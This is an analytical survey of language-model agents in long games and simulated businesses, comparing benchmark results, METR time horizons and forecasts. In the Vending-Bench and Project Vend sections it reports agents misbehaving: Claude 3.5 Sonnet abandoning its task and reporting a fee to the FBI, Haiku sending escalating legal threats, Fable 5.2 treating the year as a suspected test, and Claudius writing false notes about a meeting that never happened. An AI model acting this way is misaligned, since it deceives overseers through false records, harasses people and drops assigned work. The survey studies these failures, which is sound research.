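With four puzzles and *p* at 1 in 1,000, a player who never leaves needs 4,000 steps on average. A player whose chance of leaving is also 1 in 1,000 needs 15,000, and one who is three times as likely to leave needs 85,000. All three players finish if the run goes on long enough, but developers sometimes stop runs before then. Good notes reduce the number of steps, because a player who has written down a solution can repeat it quickly, while the formula assumes that every puzzle takes as long the second time as the first.

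The obstacles in the formula are also independent, but in many games, early choices change *p* for the rest of the run. A player who builds a weak deck in the first hour of a card game will find every later fight harder, although no single choice was fatal. Simulated businesses, which researchers also use to test models, work similarly.

Pokémon games give the player unlimited time, so a stall only delays progress. In a strategy game with rivals, such as *Civilization*, a player who makes no progress for 50 turns falls behind and can lose the game, because the rivals keep growing.

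### *Slay the Spire*

In *Slay the Spire* and its sequel, the player chooses a route through three acts, fights turn-based battles with a deck of cards, and adds cards to the deck along the way. Health carries over from one battle to the next, and death ends the run. Since the game shuffles the cards and varies the rewards and enemies, a player can't memorise a winning sequence of moves.

*AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness for *Slay the Spire 2* that gives the model the game's state and rules as text, so results depend little on how well the model can read the screen. A typical run lasts about 80 minutes. The main model makes a median of 67 strategic decisions, while a faster model or fixed rules handle roughly 500 smaller ones. For each decision, the harness builds a new prompt of about 5,000 tokens from the current state, the relevant rules and, in some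 versions, stored advice. It never sends the model a transcript of the run.

The researchers had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro play ten games with each of five versions of the harness, all at the lowest of the game's 11 difficulty levels. A win scores 100 points, and a loss scores the number of the floor where the player died plus about 17 points for each act's final boss the player beat.

| What the harness supplied | Wins out of 10 | Average score |
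|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt, no stored advice | 3 | 70.4 |
| Fuller prompt, no stored advice | 4 | 69.6 |
| Fuller prompt and hand-written strategy guides | 6 | 85.5 |
| Fuller prompt and guides made from templates | 6 | 83.3 |
| Hand-written guides and summaries of past games | 6 | 82.1 |

The largest improvement, from three wins to six, came with the strategy guides, but ten games per version are too few to establish that the guides helped. If they made no difference, a gap this large would still occur more than a third of the time. The summaries of past games added nothing at this difficulty.

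Human players win about 16% of their runs at the lowest difficulty, according to the developer's figures for 240 million runs. Gemini won three of its ten runs without stored advice, which is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 11% to 60%, so it probably plays at least as well as a typical player. This success in a game that punishes mistakes is evidence against the idea that general models can only progress aimlessly.

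However, this success depends heavily on the harness and the model. A public benchmark from May 2026 lists no wins for any of its five model configurations, and its best run ended on floor 33. Cheng and colleagues also ran two publicly available agents that use Gemini 3.1 Pro but keep adding to a single transcript. Each lost all five of its games. One agent's transcript grew to about 500,000 tokens per decision, and the other agent kept making invalid moves. These agents also differed from the researchers' own in other ways, including the version of the game and how much the model was set to think, so the growing transcript may not have been the main cause. In the researchers' harness, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek's V4 Pro each played ten games and won none. The guides and summaries gathered from Gemini's games raised Qwen's average score and lowered DeepSeek's.

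Anthropic reported a related result when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Access to notes saved in files improved Fable 5's play in *Slay the Spire* three times as much as it improved Claude Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also reached the final act three times as often. Anthropic gave no win rates, and "three times as often" could mean 3% against 1% or 90% against 30%. The comparison still suggests that how much notes help depends on the model that writes and reads them, as it did on the Claude stream, where false notes sometimes set Claude back by weeks.

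Specially trained programs give a reference for how winnable the game is. In *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, Chen and Xie (2026) trained small neural networks that choose each action without searching through possible future moves. The networks won 80.2% of games at the lowest difficulty and 8.05% at the highest. A rival program that does search ahead has a reported win rate of 80.3% at the lowest difficulty, but it leads by 5 to 8 percentage points from the fifth level upward.

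General models play mostly at the lowest difficulty, where searching ahead seems to add little, so shallow lookahead is probably not the main reason they lose there. They more likely misjudge which cards to take, which fights to accept and how much health to risk. These are planning errors in a broad sense, because they affect the rest of the run, and many small ones can add up to a weak deck. This explanation would also fit the benefit from written strategy guides, if that benefit is real.

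Chen and Xie report that at the highest difficulty most losses come in late boss fights. Gemini's seven lost games with the basic prompt averaged about 58 points. A player who dies before beating the second boss can score only about 50, so some of those runs ended in the third act. A late death could result from a bad move in the last fight or from a deck that was never good enough, so the timing of the losses doesn't settle what caused them.

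Restarting games from a saved point would show whether Gemini loses because of its earlier choices or because of how it plays against the final boss. The software that Chen and Xie used can reproduce any run exactly and restart it from any position. A researcher could give Gemini a position that a trained network had reached just before the final boss, and give the network one that Gemini had reached. If Gemini won from the network's position and the network lost from Gemini's, Gemini's earlier choices would be the cause.

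Agents for the original *Slay the Spire* have done less well. *AlphaDefect* (2026), a paper on an expert-level program for the sequel, describes agents that play full runs of the first game as still weak at the lowest difficulty. It also mentions an earlier experiment in which language-model agents played below the level of an average person throughout and did worse on the challenges that people find harder. The models therefore seem to struggle with the same things as people, as one would expect if they lose because of poor play rather than a quirk of the interface.

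### *NetHack*

*NetHack* is closer to the sudden ruin that the formula describes. The player descends through more than 50 levels of a dungeon, managing food and equipment and fighting or avoiding monsters. A winning run often takes tens of thousands of actions, and death ends the game permanently. Each new game normally generates a new dungeon, so a model may know the rules and the monsters from its training data but not the map.

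*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 2026 models on *NetHack* using a standard benchmark score. The score takes the deepest level and the highest experience level a model reached, and gives the share of human games that were won after getting that far. A score of 25% means that people went on to win a quarter of those games, not that the model won a quarter of its own.

The best single game by a model with the researchers' harness scored 25.7%, compared with 20.6% for the best previously published game. The harness records every observation, action and result in a log file that the model can search by writing code. The comparison agent was the same kind of coding agent without the log, so its only long-term memory was the notes it wrote.

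The researchers also had an agent play five games in a row in the same dungeon and keep its log from one game to the next. The best score in such a series was 40.8%, and scores with the log were up to 2.2 times those without it. Part of the rise over a series is due to chance, because the best of five attempts is usually better than a single attempt. For example, a player with a 9% chance of finishing one game has a 38% chance of finishing at least one of five. But the agent without the log also had five attempts, so chance doesn't explain its lower scores.

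Repeating the same dungeon makes *NetHack* somewhat more like Pokémon. Death still ends the game, but the agent keeps a record of the map and of what killed it, so it can use one failure to avoid the next. The result is good evidence that models can learn from a complete record of their mistakes, but weaker evidence of how they would perform in a new dungeon, where knowledge of the old map would be useless.

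A complete log also lets the agent check doubtful notes, such as Claude's false "cleared Mt. Moon", against the original record. In combined tests on the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games and *NetHack*, Fox and colleagues attributed the gains to full log access and found that extra tools for writing notes added little.

These scores don't show whether the models died from reckless plans or from single slips, such as attacking the wrong monster. The log helped, which suggests that some deaths repeated avoidable mistakes. To find out how many did, researchers could record the cause of each death and whether the agent had met the same danger before.

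### *Factorio*

The factory-building game *Factorio* tests how players handle compounding choices more than sudden loss. The player mines materials and builds machines that make parts for more machines, so a poor layout limits everything built on top of it. *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) gave language models 24 tasks with fixed resources and an open-ended task of building the largest factory they could.

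The models showed promising skills over short stretches but did badly when resources were tight, which the researchers attributed to the models' weak analysis of their own errors. In the open-ended task, the models discovered useful improvements such as electric drills but failed at more complex automation, such as manufacturing electronic circuits, which requires several production lines to work together. The researchers also found weak spatial reasoning in both settings.

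The pattern suggests that both causes contribute. A model that can't work out why a machine has stopped will accumulate small faults, and one that can't plan a production chain won't build a complex factory even if each machine works. But these results date from March 2025, before any general model was publicly known to have finished a Pokémon game, so they are a poor guide to what current models would do.

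### *Civilization*

In *Civilization VI*, the player founds cities and develops a society over more than 300 turns, competing with rivals that the game controls. The player can win in six ways, including through science, culture and conquest. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) connected four models to the game in April 2026 and recorded 23 complete games. The models received the game's state as text and acted through 76 tools, such as those for moving a unit or choosing what a city should build. All four had the same written playbook, with advice on when to expand and what to check.

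| Model | Games | Wins | Defeats with a missed warning | Stated plans carried out within 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 3 of 6 | 48.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 0 | 4 of 8 | 63.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 1 | – |

All three wins came through science on the easier of two maps. The models won none of the four games on the other map, which allowed only a military victory. The sample is too small to rank the models, and the researchers didn't test a simple scripted player for comparison.

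How the models lost is more informative than their win rate. A model in this set-up sees only the information it requests, while a person sees the map and the scores at a glance. The playbook advised checking every 20 turns how close each rival was to winning, but the models checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In 8 of the 20 defeats, a check would have shown a rival approaching victory at least 20 turns before the end, but the model didn't check during those last 20 turns. Andrews and colleagues don't claim that checking would have saved those games, and 20 turns may have been too few to catch up.

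The models also often failed to do what they had said they would. The playbook called for a diary entry each turn with concrete plans for the next 5 to 10 turns. The researchers compared 142 of these plans with what followed, giving half credit for plans that a model carried out partly. The combined score was 57.7% after 10 turns and 63.4% after 20. After 20 turns, the models had not acted on 27.5% of the plans, such as founding a second city or checking rivals' progress.

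The models may have had good reason to abandon some plans, and the measure can't distinguish those cases from neglect. The measure also predicted success poorly in this small sample, since Claude Opus 4.6 carried out the smallest share of its plans and won the most games. But going without a second city is probably rarely good strategy, and the playbook included a warning that a slow start is hard to recover from.

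The models usually fell behind gradually, not through one terrible decision. By turn 100, the three models with more than one game had four to five cities on average, which matched the playbook's target. Scores were close at turn 50, but from about then the stronger runs pulled away and the weaker ones built up deficits they couldn't recover from within the game. Differences in science contributed most to the gap, since each discovery makes later ones easier. This looks like accumulated error, though the errors were often failures to check or follow through rather than wrong calculations.

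The current score can also hide a developing problem. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) studies *Freeciv*, a free game modelled on *Civilization*, where investments often take many turns to produce benefits, so the side with the higher score may have the worse position. Across eight strategy games, the paper found that the higher-scoring position was the worse one in 8% to 68% of the pairs it compared. In Pokémon, a player with six badges is almost always ahead of one with five, so a model can safely judge its progress by badges. A model that judges its progress by the score in a strategy game will tend to neglect investment, as the agents that Jin and colleagues tested did with city development.

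Models can learn from such losses when the harness gives them a way to. Jin and colleagues had their agent write lessons after each game and use them in the next. On four maps, it consistently did better in its fifth game than in its first. As with the repeated *NetHack* dungeon, a loss ended only one game in a longer series.

The *Civilization* results may be out of date, because the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% shortly before those games to almost 100% by September. That gain may not carry over to *Civilization*, since ARC-AGI-3 puzzles are far shorter and the player can retry them. Repeating the games with GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2, using the same playbook and maps, would show whether the newest models check on their rivals and finish what they plan.

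## Do game milestones track progress on other measures?

Anthropic already had plenty of standard tests when it began publicising Claude's Pokémon play. The Information reported that Anthropic's researchers treated those tests as routine and hoped odder assignments would suggest improvements they hadn't thought of. For the game to also measure general progress, models that play better should score better on other tests, and game milestones should arrive at about the time other abilities rise. Researchers have compared models' play with their other scores only for battles and short games, where the correlation is moderate. Over time, progress in the game lagged well behind programming ability in 2025 and caught up in 2026.

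### Battles and benchmark scores

Most benchmark scores rise and fall together. BenchPress is a table of public scores in which two numbers per model are enough to predict most of the rest. If a model has the numbers *a*₁ and *a*₂, and a benchmark has the weights *b*₁ and *b*₂, then

predicted score = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂.

This formula accounts for 91% of the variation in scores in the version that Karten and colleagues used for PokéAgent, which covers 83 models and 49 benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* describes a later version with 84 models and 133 benchmarks, which has much the same structure, although public scores exist for only 23.3% of its model-benchmark pairs.

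Karten and colleagues added battle results for the 16 models that appeared in both data sets. The battles ran on a copy of Pokémon Showdown, an online battle simulator, and each model's score was again its expected chance of winning. The two numbers accounted for only 27% of the variation in battle scores. They also compared rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The size of the correlation averaged 0.45 across the benchmarks, and the largest was 0.77. They concluded that battling is "nearly orthogonal", or almost unrelated, to standard benchmarks.

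A correlation of 0.45 across 16 models suggests a real but moderate link, since the average size of the correlation would be about 0.2 if there were no true relationship. Noise may hide part of the link. The paper's cost figures imply that GPT-5.2 played about 130 games on one of the ladders, but MiniMax M2.5 played only about 11, too few to place a model precisely. The set-up also varied between models. GPT-5.2 wrote an average of 4,270 tokens per turn and Claude Opus 4.6 only 137, so some models may have had much more chance to think.

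Karten and colleagues offer a different explanation, which may also be partly right. Questions in a maths or coding benchmark are independent, so a mistake on one doesn't affect the others. In a battle, weaker models often followed a small error with worse ones and lost games they could still have won. Qwen models sometimes kept recalculating damage and rechecking basic rules while the battle went on.

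Liu, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *PokéAI*, found a closer link. They had language models fight 50 wild Pokémon in Mt. Moon with a fixed team and five healing potions. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each won about 81% of the battles, Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 75.8%, and an experienced human player won 86%. Models with higher scores on LLM Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers, generally won more battles. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which won more than some models with higher Arena scores. Liu and colleagues call the correlation strong but give no coefficient.

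The two studies are compatible. Liu and colleagues included a very small Qwen model that did worse than random button presses, and almost any test will correlate with general ability when the models range from very weak to strong. Their battles were also easy, with opponents averaging about level 8 while the player's main Pokémon was at level 15. The PokéAgent models faced other AI systems. Most of the PokéAgent models were large and recent, so there was less difference in general ability to detect.

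Neither result is much evidence of how a model would handle a long playthrough. A PokéAgent battle lasted about 20 turns on average, and in both studies the model received the state of the battle as text. It didn't have to find a door, recognise a switch or rely on notes from last week, all of which stopped Claude in *Pokémon Red*. A model could battle well and still get stuck in the mansion on Cinnabar Island for a month.

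### Other games

Puzzle game scores seem to track standard tests better. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) ran 13 models on six games and compared their scores with common benchmarks. Sokoban and Tetris scores correlated with maths and coding scores, while scores on *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom game full of dialogue, correlated with language scores. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025), which uses the same kind of harness, compared game scores with 20 benchmarks and also found that Sokoban correlated strongly with maths and coding.

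The harness affects whether game scores can be usefully compared with other measures. Without it, 40% of the runs in *lmgame-Bench*, not counting those by text-only models, failed to beat random play, while 86.7% of runs with it did better than random. In the puzzle games, the harness supplied the board as text, so those scores, like scores on a maths test, mostly don't measure vision. The correlation might be weaker if the models had to read the board from the screen.

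*lmgame-Bench* also includes an experiment, which is better evidence than a correlation. The researchers trained a model on Sokoban or Tetris, and it then improved on Blocksworld, a planning problem about stacking blocks, and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Some of what a model learns from a puzzle game therefore carries over, at least to other short tasks.

No study appears to have correlated progress through a long game with scores on agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, and there is barely enough data to do so. PokéAgent ran five models to the first badge in one harness. Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, so an unrelated ranking would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching perfectly. In *SpeedrunBench*, three models reached the first badge of *Pokémon Blue* playing from the screen, which raises the chance of a perfect match to 1 in 6.

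Frame counts separated those three models, but a second test in the same benchmark did not distinguish between models. Each model received a recording of Claude Opus 5's run and 200 attempts to shorten it. That run took about 396% of the human record, and every model ended near 395%, so the attempts barely shortened it.

### Claude's milestones beside METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of how AI agents improve over time comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. It gives models more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

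chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵏ),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *k* sets how steeply the chance falls, and *h* is the model's time horizon. At *t* = *h*, the chance is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a horizon of two hours doesn't mean a model can work alone for two hours. It measures the difficulty of the task, and models usually finish much faster than people.

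The table sets these horizons beside the furthest point that each model had reached in Pokémon by the end of its main public run.

| Model | Main run | METR horizon | Furthest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025 | About 50 minutes | 3 badges |
| o3 | Mid-2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | Finished *Red*, fuller harness |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Finished *Red*, fuller harness |
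| Claude Opus 4.5 | From November 2025 | About 5 hours | 8 badges, Victory Road |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | From February 2026 | About 12 hours | Victory Road |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | Not published by August 2026 | Finished *Red* |

The o3 and GPT-5 horizons come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a running commentary on METR's results. The Opus 4.5 and 4.6 horizons come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

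Within the Claude family, game progress and METR time horizon both rise. Across companies the two don't match. GPT-5 finished *Pokémon Red* and Opus 4.6 didn't, although Opus 4.6's horizon was more than five times as long. On METR's curve, GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% chance on tasks of 25 minutes, which puts *k*, the steepness of the curve, at about 0.8. An average person needs about 26 hours to finish the game. If it were an ordinary METR task, GPT-5 would have had about a 12% chance of finishing it and Opus 4.6, with the same *k*, about 35%.

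The harness explains much of the reversal, since GPT-5 had a map. But *Pokémon Red* also doesn't fit METR's scale well. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could share the work. Players can't split up *Pokémon Red* that way, since each part of the game unlocks the next, but they could take turns with one saved game, and a newcomer would need only a short briefing before the next dungeon. The game therefore falls somewhere between one 26-hour task and a string of shorter ones. It also lets a model retry for months, while METR's tests limit time and tokens.

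*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest results. By November 2026, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold rise each year, the rate that *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated early in 2026. It also forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, which had not happened by November. The horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, roughly five doublings in 20 months, though the change of tasks makes the comparison approximate.

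### Why the game lagged in 2025

METR's measure kept rising during the nine months when Claude stayed at three badges. In mid-2025 Claude Opus 4 tied for the longest horizon that METR had recorded at an 80% success rate, 20 minutes, according to tdo. So it had overtaken Claude 3.7 Sonnet on METR's tasks while getting no further in the story. Claude Opus 4.5 came only two months after Sonnet 4.5, the last of the four models stuck at three badges. It is unlikely that nearly all of the rise from 50 minutes to Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours happened in those two months. Judging Claude by its badges in 2025 would therefore have missed most of its progress in programming.

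One cause is that milestones are thresholds. Suppose a model has a chance *p* per step of getting past a certain obstacle, and its run lasts 35,000 steps. The chance that it gets through is 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁵⁰⁰⁰. If each new release improves *p* tenfold, the results look like this:

| Release | Chance per step | Chance of getting past in the run |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3% |
| Second | 1 in 100,000 | 30% |
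| Third | 1 in 10,000 | 97% |

If three releases in a row each improved by the same factor, a viewer would probably see two failures and then a success at a game milestone. METR's tasks range from short to long, so similar gains would produce some extra successes with each release. Step counts also show gains between milestones, as they did when Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5.

The game also depends on abilities that programming hardly uses. A programming agent reads text, gets precise error messages and often has a person to correct it. In the Rocket hideout, Claude had to tell spinning tiles from boxes in a coarse picture, with no one to help. A model's weakest necessary skill limits how well it plays Pokémon, so improvement in other skills may have no effect until that one improves. METR found something comparable in other kinds of work, where time horizons rose along similar curves but at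 very different levels.

On METR's own tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon is therefore a weak predictor of success on any one task, such as *Pokémon Red*.

METR's figures are not exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too high or too low. The rise from 50 minutes to five hours in 2025 is much larger than that, so it is not in doubt.

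### How well did forecasters read the game?

Forecasts help show how well people watching the stream could judge Claude's progress from it. Metaculus' *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* (2025) opened on 11 March 2025, two weeks after the public stream started. An early snapshot, with five forecasters, had a median forecast of 13 July 2025, about four months away, and gave a 4.9% chance that Claude would not finish by the end of the year. A later snapshot, with eight forecasters, had moved the estimate past the end of 2025. Claude finished in May 2026, about 14 months after the question opened.

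The first forecasters may have extrapolated from Claude's rapid progress that winter, from a model that couldn't leave the first house to one that earned three badges. One person following the question later said the 2025 forecast had clearly overestimated Claude's speed, and took part of the blame for regularly giving the other forecasters updates and impressions.

Forecasters also mostly didn't expect a rival to finish first. On Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, the market *Will an LLM other than Claude beat Pokémon Red before Claude does?* stood at 38% in March 2025, with six traders. OpenAI's o3 finished the game that summer. A bigger Manifold market, *What will happen during the fourth run of Claude Plays Pokemon?*, had 110 traders. It gave Claude a 37% chance of a fourth badge and a 34% chance of getting the lift key in the Rocket hideout. Claude managed neither until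 Opus 4.5. Those odds were reasonable, since they put both events below 50%, but a single run can't show whether they were well calibrated.

The forecasts improved once few obstacles remained. By the same follower's account, from February 2026 Metaculus forecasters mostly expected a win in May or June. By then Claude had already reached Victory Road, and they had to predict only when a model would get through one cave and beat the league, whereas in early 2025 they had to predict progress through a dozen obstacles that no Claude model had tried.

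Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made predictions about games and software at the same time, so the two can be compared. In January 2026 she gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year a model would play Pokémon or a similar game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, with a harness no more helpful than Claude's. In August, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, counted this as achieved, citing Opus 4.7's win and Claude Fable 5's run of *FireRed*, which it put at about 50 hours. She had given a 20% chance to a harder prediction, that a model would match a top player of *Slay the Spire 2* who had practised for 50 hours, and that had not come true.

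Cotra's median forecast for METR's time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By March, when Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours, she thought her forecast was much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the forecast, although the new tasks are harder. In August she judged games to be a bit ahead of what she had expected and maths well ahead. The game milestones and the other measures were therefore moving the same way in 2026, unlike the year before.

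The answer depends partly on what it means to play as well as a child. Cotra thinks games are most interesting as a test of whether a model can improve over several hours of play, and that the fairest comparison counts computation. She estimates that a child's brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a leading model does perhaps 4 × 10¹¹ per token. By that measure, 50 hours of a child's play equals about 450 million tokens, and she concludes that Claude learns the game more efficiently. Outsiders can't check this because they don't have a token count for the Fable 5 run. Gemini 3 Pro used 1.88 billion tokens on *Pokémon Crystal*, about four times the child's total. Both of Cotra's estimates are rough, and changing either by a factor of ten could reverse the conclusion.

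### What a public run can and can't show

Pokémon's strength is that ordinary viewers can follow it. Few people can judge whether a score of 75% on a programming benchmark is impressive, but anyone who played the game as a child can see when Claude is trying to walk through a wall. One reader of the 2025 post on Opus 4.5 valued it for this reason, writing that benchmark tasks are often surprising once you look at them, while a familiar game gives a feeling for what the model finds hard. Viewers could see the deliberate fainting in Mt. Moon and the neglect of items on the ground, both of which a single score would have recorded as a lack of progress.

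Public runs can also reveal large jumps in ability, but they rank models of similar ability poorly. If two models face the same obstacle and the better one is *a* times as likely to get past it at each step, the weaker one will still get past first with probability 1 ÷ (1 + *a*). Luck matters somewhat less over four such obstacles in a row.

| How much better the stronger model is | Weaker one finishes first, one obstacle | Weaker one finishes first, four obstacles |
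|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 45% | 40% |
| 2 times | 33% | 17% |
| 10 times | 9% | 0.2% |

With one run each, a model that is 20% better will look worse than its rival almost half the time. The gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 was much bigger, with Opus 4.5 taking roughly 200,000 steps to reach Victory Road and Opus 4.6 roughly 30,000. If the two had been equally good and the game had four equal obstacles, a gap that large would appear in under 2% of pairs of runs, so even two runs are decent evidence of a real improvement. Smaller gaps are much weaker evidence, given how widely Claude Sonnet 4.5's times varied in PokéAgent.

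METR runs each model about a thousand times, with six attempts per task, but still struggles to distinguish between the top models with similar scores. Its 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the lower end was barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5. METR also warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on that task set, because it has too few tasks that long.

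## Do the same failures appear in long real-world tasks?

Some observers took the Pokémon stalls as a sign that the same models would get stuck in long jobs, such as running a shop or building an application. Long jobs would support that claim if models stalled in similar ways and for the same reason, and if the same remedies helped. The evidence is fairly good for the models of 2025 but weaker for the leading models of late 2026, which can run a simulated business for a year without breaking down.

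### A vending machine run by email

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which simulates a vending business, is the test closest to a Pokémon run. It makes each part of the job easy in order to test whether length alone causes trouble. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's spot. It finds wholesalers with a search engine and orders from them by email, and another language model writes their replies. A second agent stands in for an on-site worker who fills the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. Sales depend on price, weekday, season and weather.

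The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save notes in three kinds of storage. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each model played five times, and one person with no preparation played once, for five hours.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average day on which sales stopped | Share of the run before sales stopped |
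|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 80% |
| Person | $844 | $844 | 67 | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50% |

Net worth is cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price, and an agent that does nothing slowly falls below $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended below $500 in its worst run, in which it sold nothing, yet its average was more than twice the person's result. It made money in three of its five runs. Someone who watched only one run, as viewers of the Pokémon streams usually do, could have concluded that the model did well or that it failed. The person was still selling when their one run ended, but a single run can't show how often people would fail.

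### How the runs broke down

Most of the failures began when an agent wrongly assumed that an order had arrived. The wholesaler's email gave an expected arrival date, and on the morning of that date the agent told its helper to stock the machine. The goods often arrived later in the day, so the helper reported an error. Waiting or checking the storage again would have solved the problem, but the agent looked for another solution.

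Claude's false "cleared Mt. Moon" note caused a stall in a similar way. The vending agents' error was easier to detect, because checking the storage again would have shown that the goods had arrived, whereas each defeat in the cave seemed to confirm Claude's note.

The models then repeated themselves, as models did in Pokémon. Claude 3.5 Haiku had checked its storage once, before a delivery came, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day, threatening legal action on deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini began typing out the name of the command that moves time forward instead of issuing it, and continued for about 1,300 messages even though nothing happened.

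Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behavior in its shortest run resembles the panic that Google described in Gemini, but was much more extreme. Sonnet couldn't stock the machine and wrongly thought that ten days without sales would end the business. It appealed to a support team that didn't exist and announced that the business had closed. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. The harness kept reminding it to continue, but it replied that "the business is dead", and its last message was empty.

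The models also misidentified causes. In another failed run, Sonnet had not understood how to stock the vending machine, but it blamed poor sales on the machine's location and started looking into permits for a new site. Opus 4.5 made the same kind of mistake with the switches and barriers in the mansion on Cinnabar Island, though that puzzle was much harder. Opus 4.5 was also held up at Erika's gym because it fixated on a goal that looked close. That failure has no clear counterpart in the vending runs, perhaps because a business has no exit to reach.

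A few runs recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared at message 245 that its business had failed. About 800 messages later, it reread an email, noticed the date, and realized that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock the machine. It then resumed selling. Viewers of the Claude stream noticed the resemblance and discussed the vending paper while Claude was stuck around Mt. Moon.

These failures had worse consequences in the vending business than in Pokémon, however. A Pokémon agent with a bad plan still presses buttons and may find the exit by chance, but a vending agent that gives up sells nothing and loses $2 a day.

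### Have newer models stopped collapsing?

The leading models no longer seem to get worse over long runs. *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, the company Backlund and Petersson founded, is a harder version of the original test that simulates a full year. Suppliers may overcharge, switch the terms or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of decline, while the leading models in the original test used their tools less and less as the days went by.

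The scores below are average bank balances at the end of the year. Some come from the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard and the rest from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026).

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
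| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

The earnings ranking only partly matches the models' Pokémon results. Opus 4.7, which finished *Red*, earned more than Opus 4.6, which got stuck in Victory Road. But Fable 5.1 earned less than either, although its predecessor, Fable 5, had finished *FireRed* from screenshots alone. Opus 5.5 also earned less than Opus 5, so newer models don't always earn more.

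Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, about four times what Astra, the best model, made. No person earned that amount in the simulation. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, points out that the final balance in such tests reveals little about why an agent did well or badly.

Andon Labs did report a reason for Claude Fable 5.2's result. According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, the company said the model came 12th and spent the year suspecting that it was taking a test. Fable 5.2 remembered the original paper, including how the simulation calculates demand. When a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained, it took the event for a trap. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly.

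A fixed idea shaped Fable 5.2's whole run, as one did when Opus 4.5 dismissed items on the ground in Silph Co. Fable 5.2's idea was largely right, though, because the rules do include dishonest suppliers and demands for refunds. The test is contaminated, as Pokémon is, but remembering the test doesn't seem to have helped here.

### Agents outside the simulation

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in a San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, handled stock, prices and orders for several weeks. The shop lost money at first, which IntuitionLabs blames on a discount scheme and other errors.

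Anthropic's own report on the shop describes failures similar to those on the Claude stream, including decisions that did not last and false notes. Claudius agreed that discounts for Anthropic staff made little sense, since nearly all its customers worked there, and announced that it would end them. Within days it was offering them again. Its notes also described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. Unlike a Pokémon agent, Claudius had to deal with customers who were trying to talk it into bad bargains.

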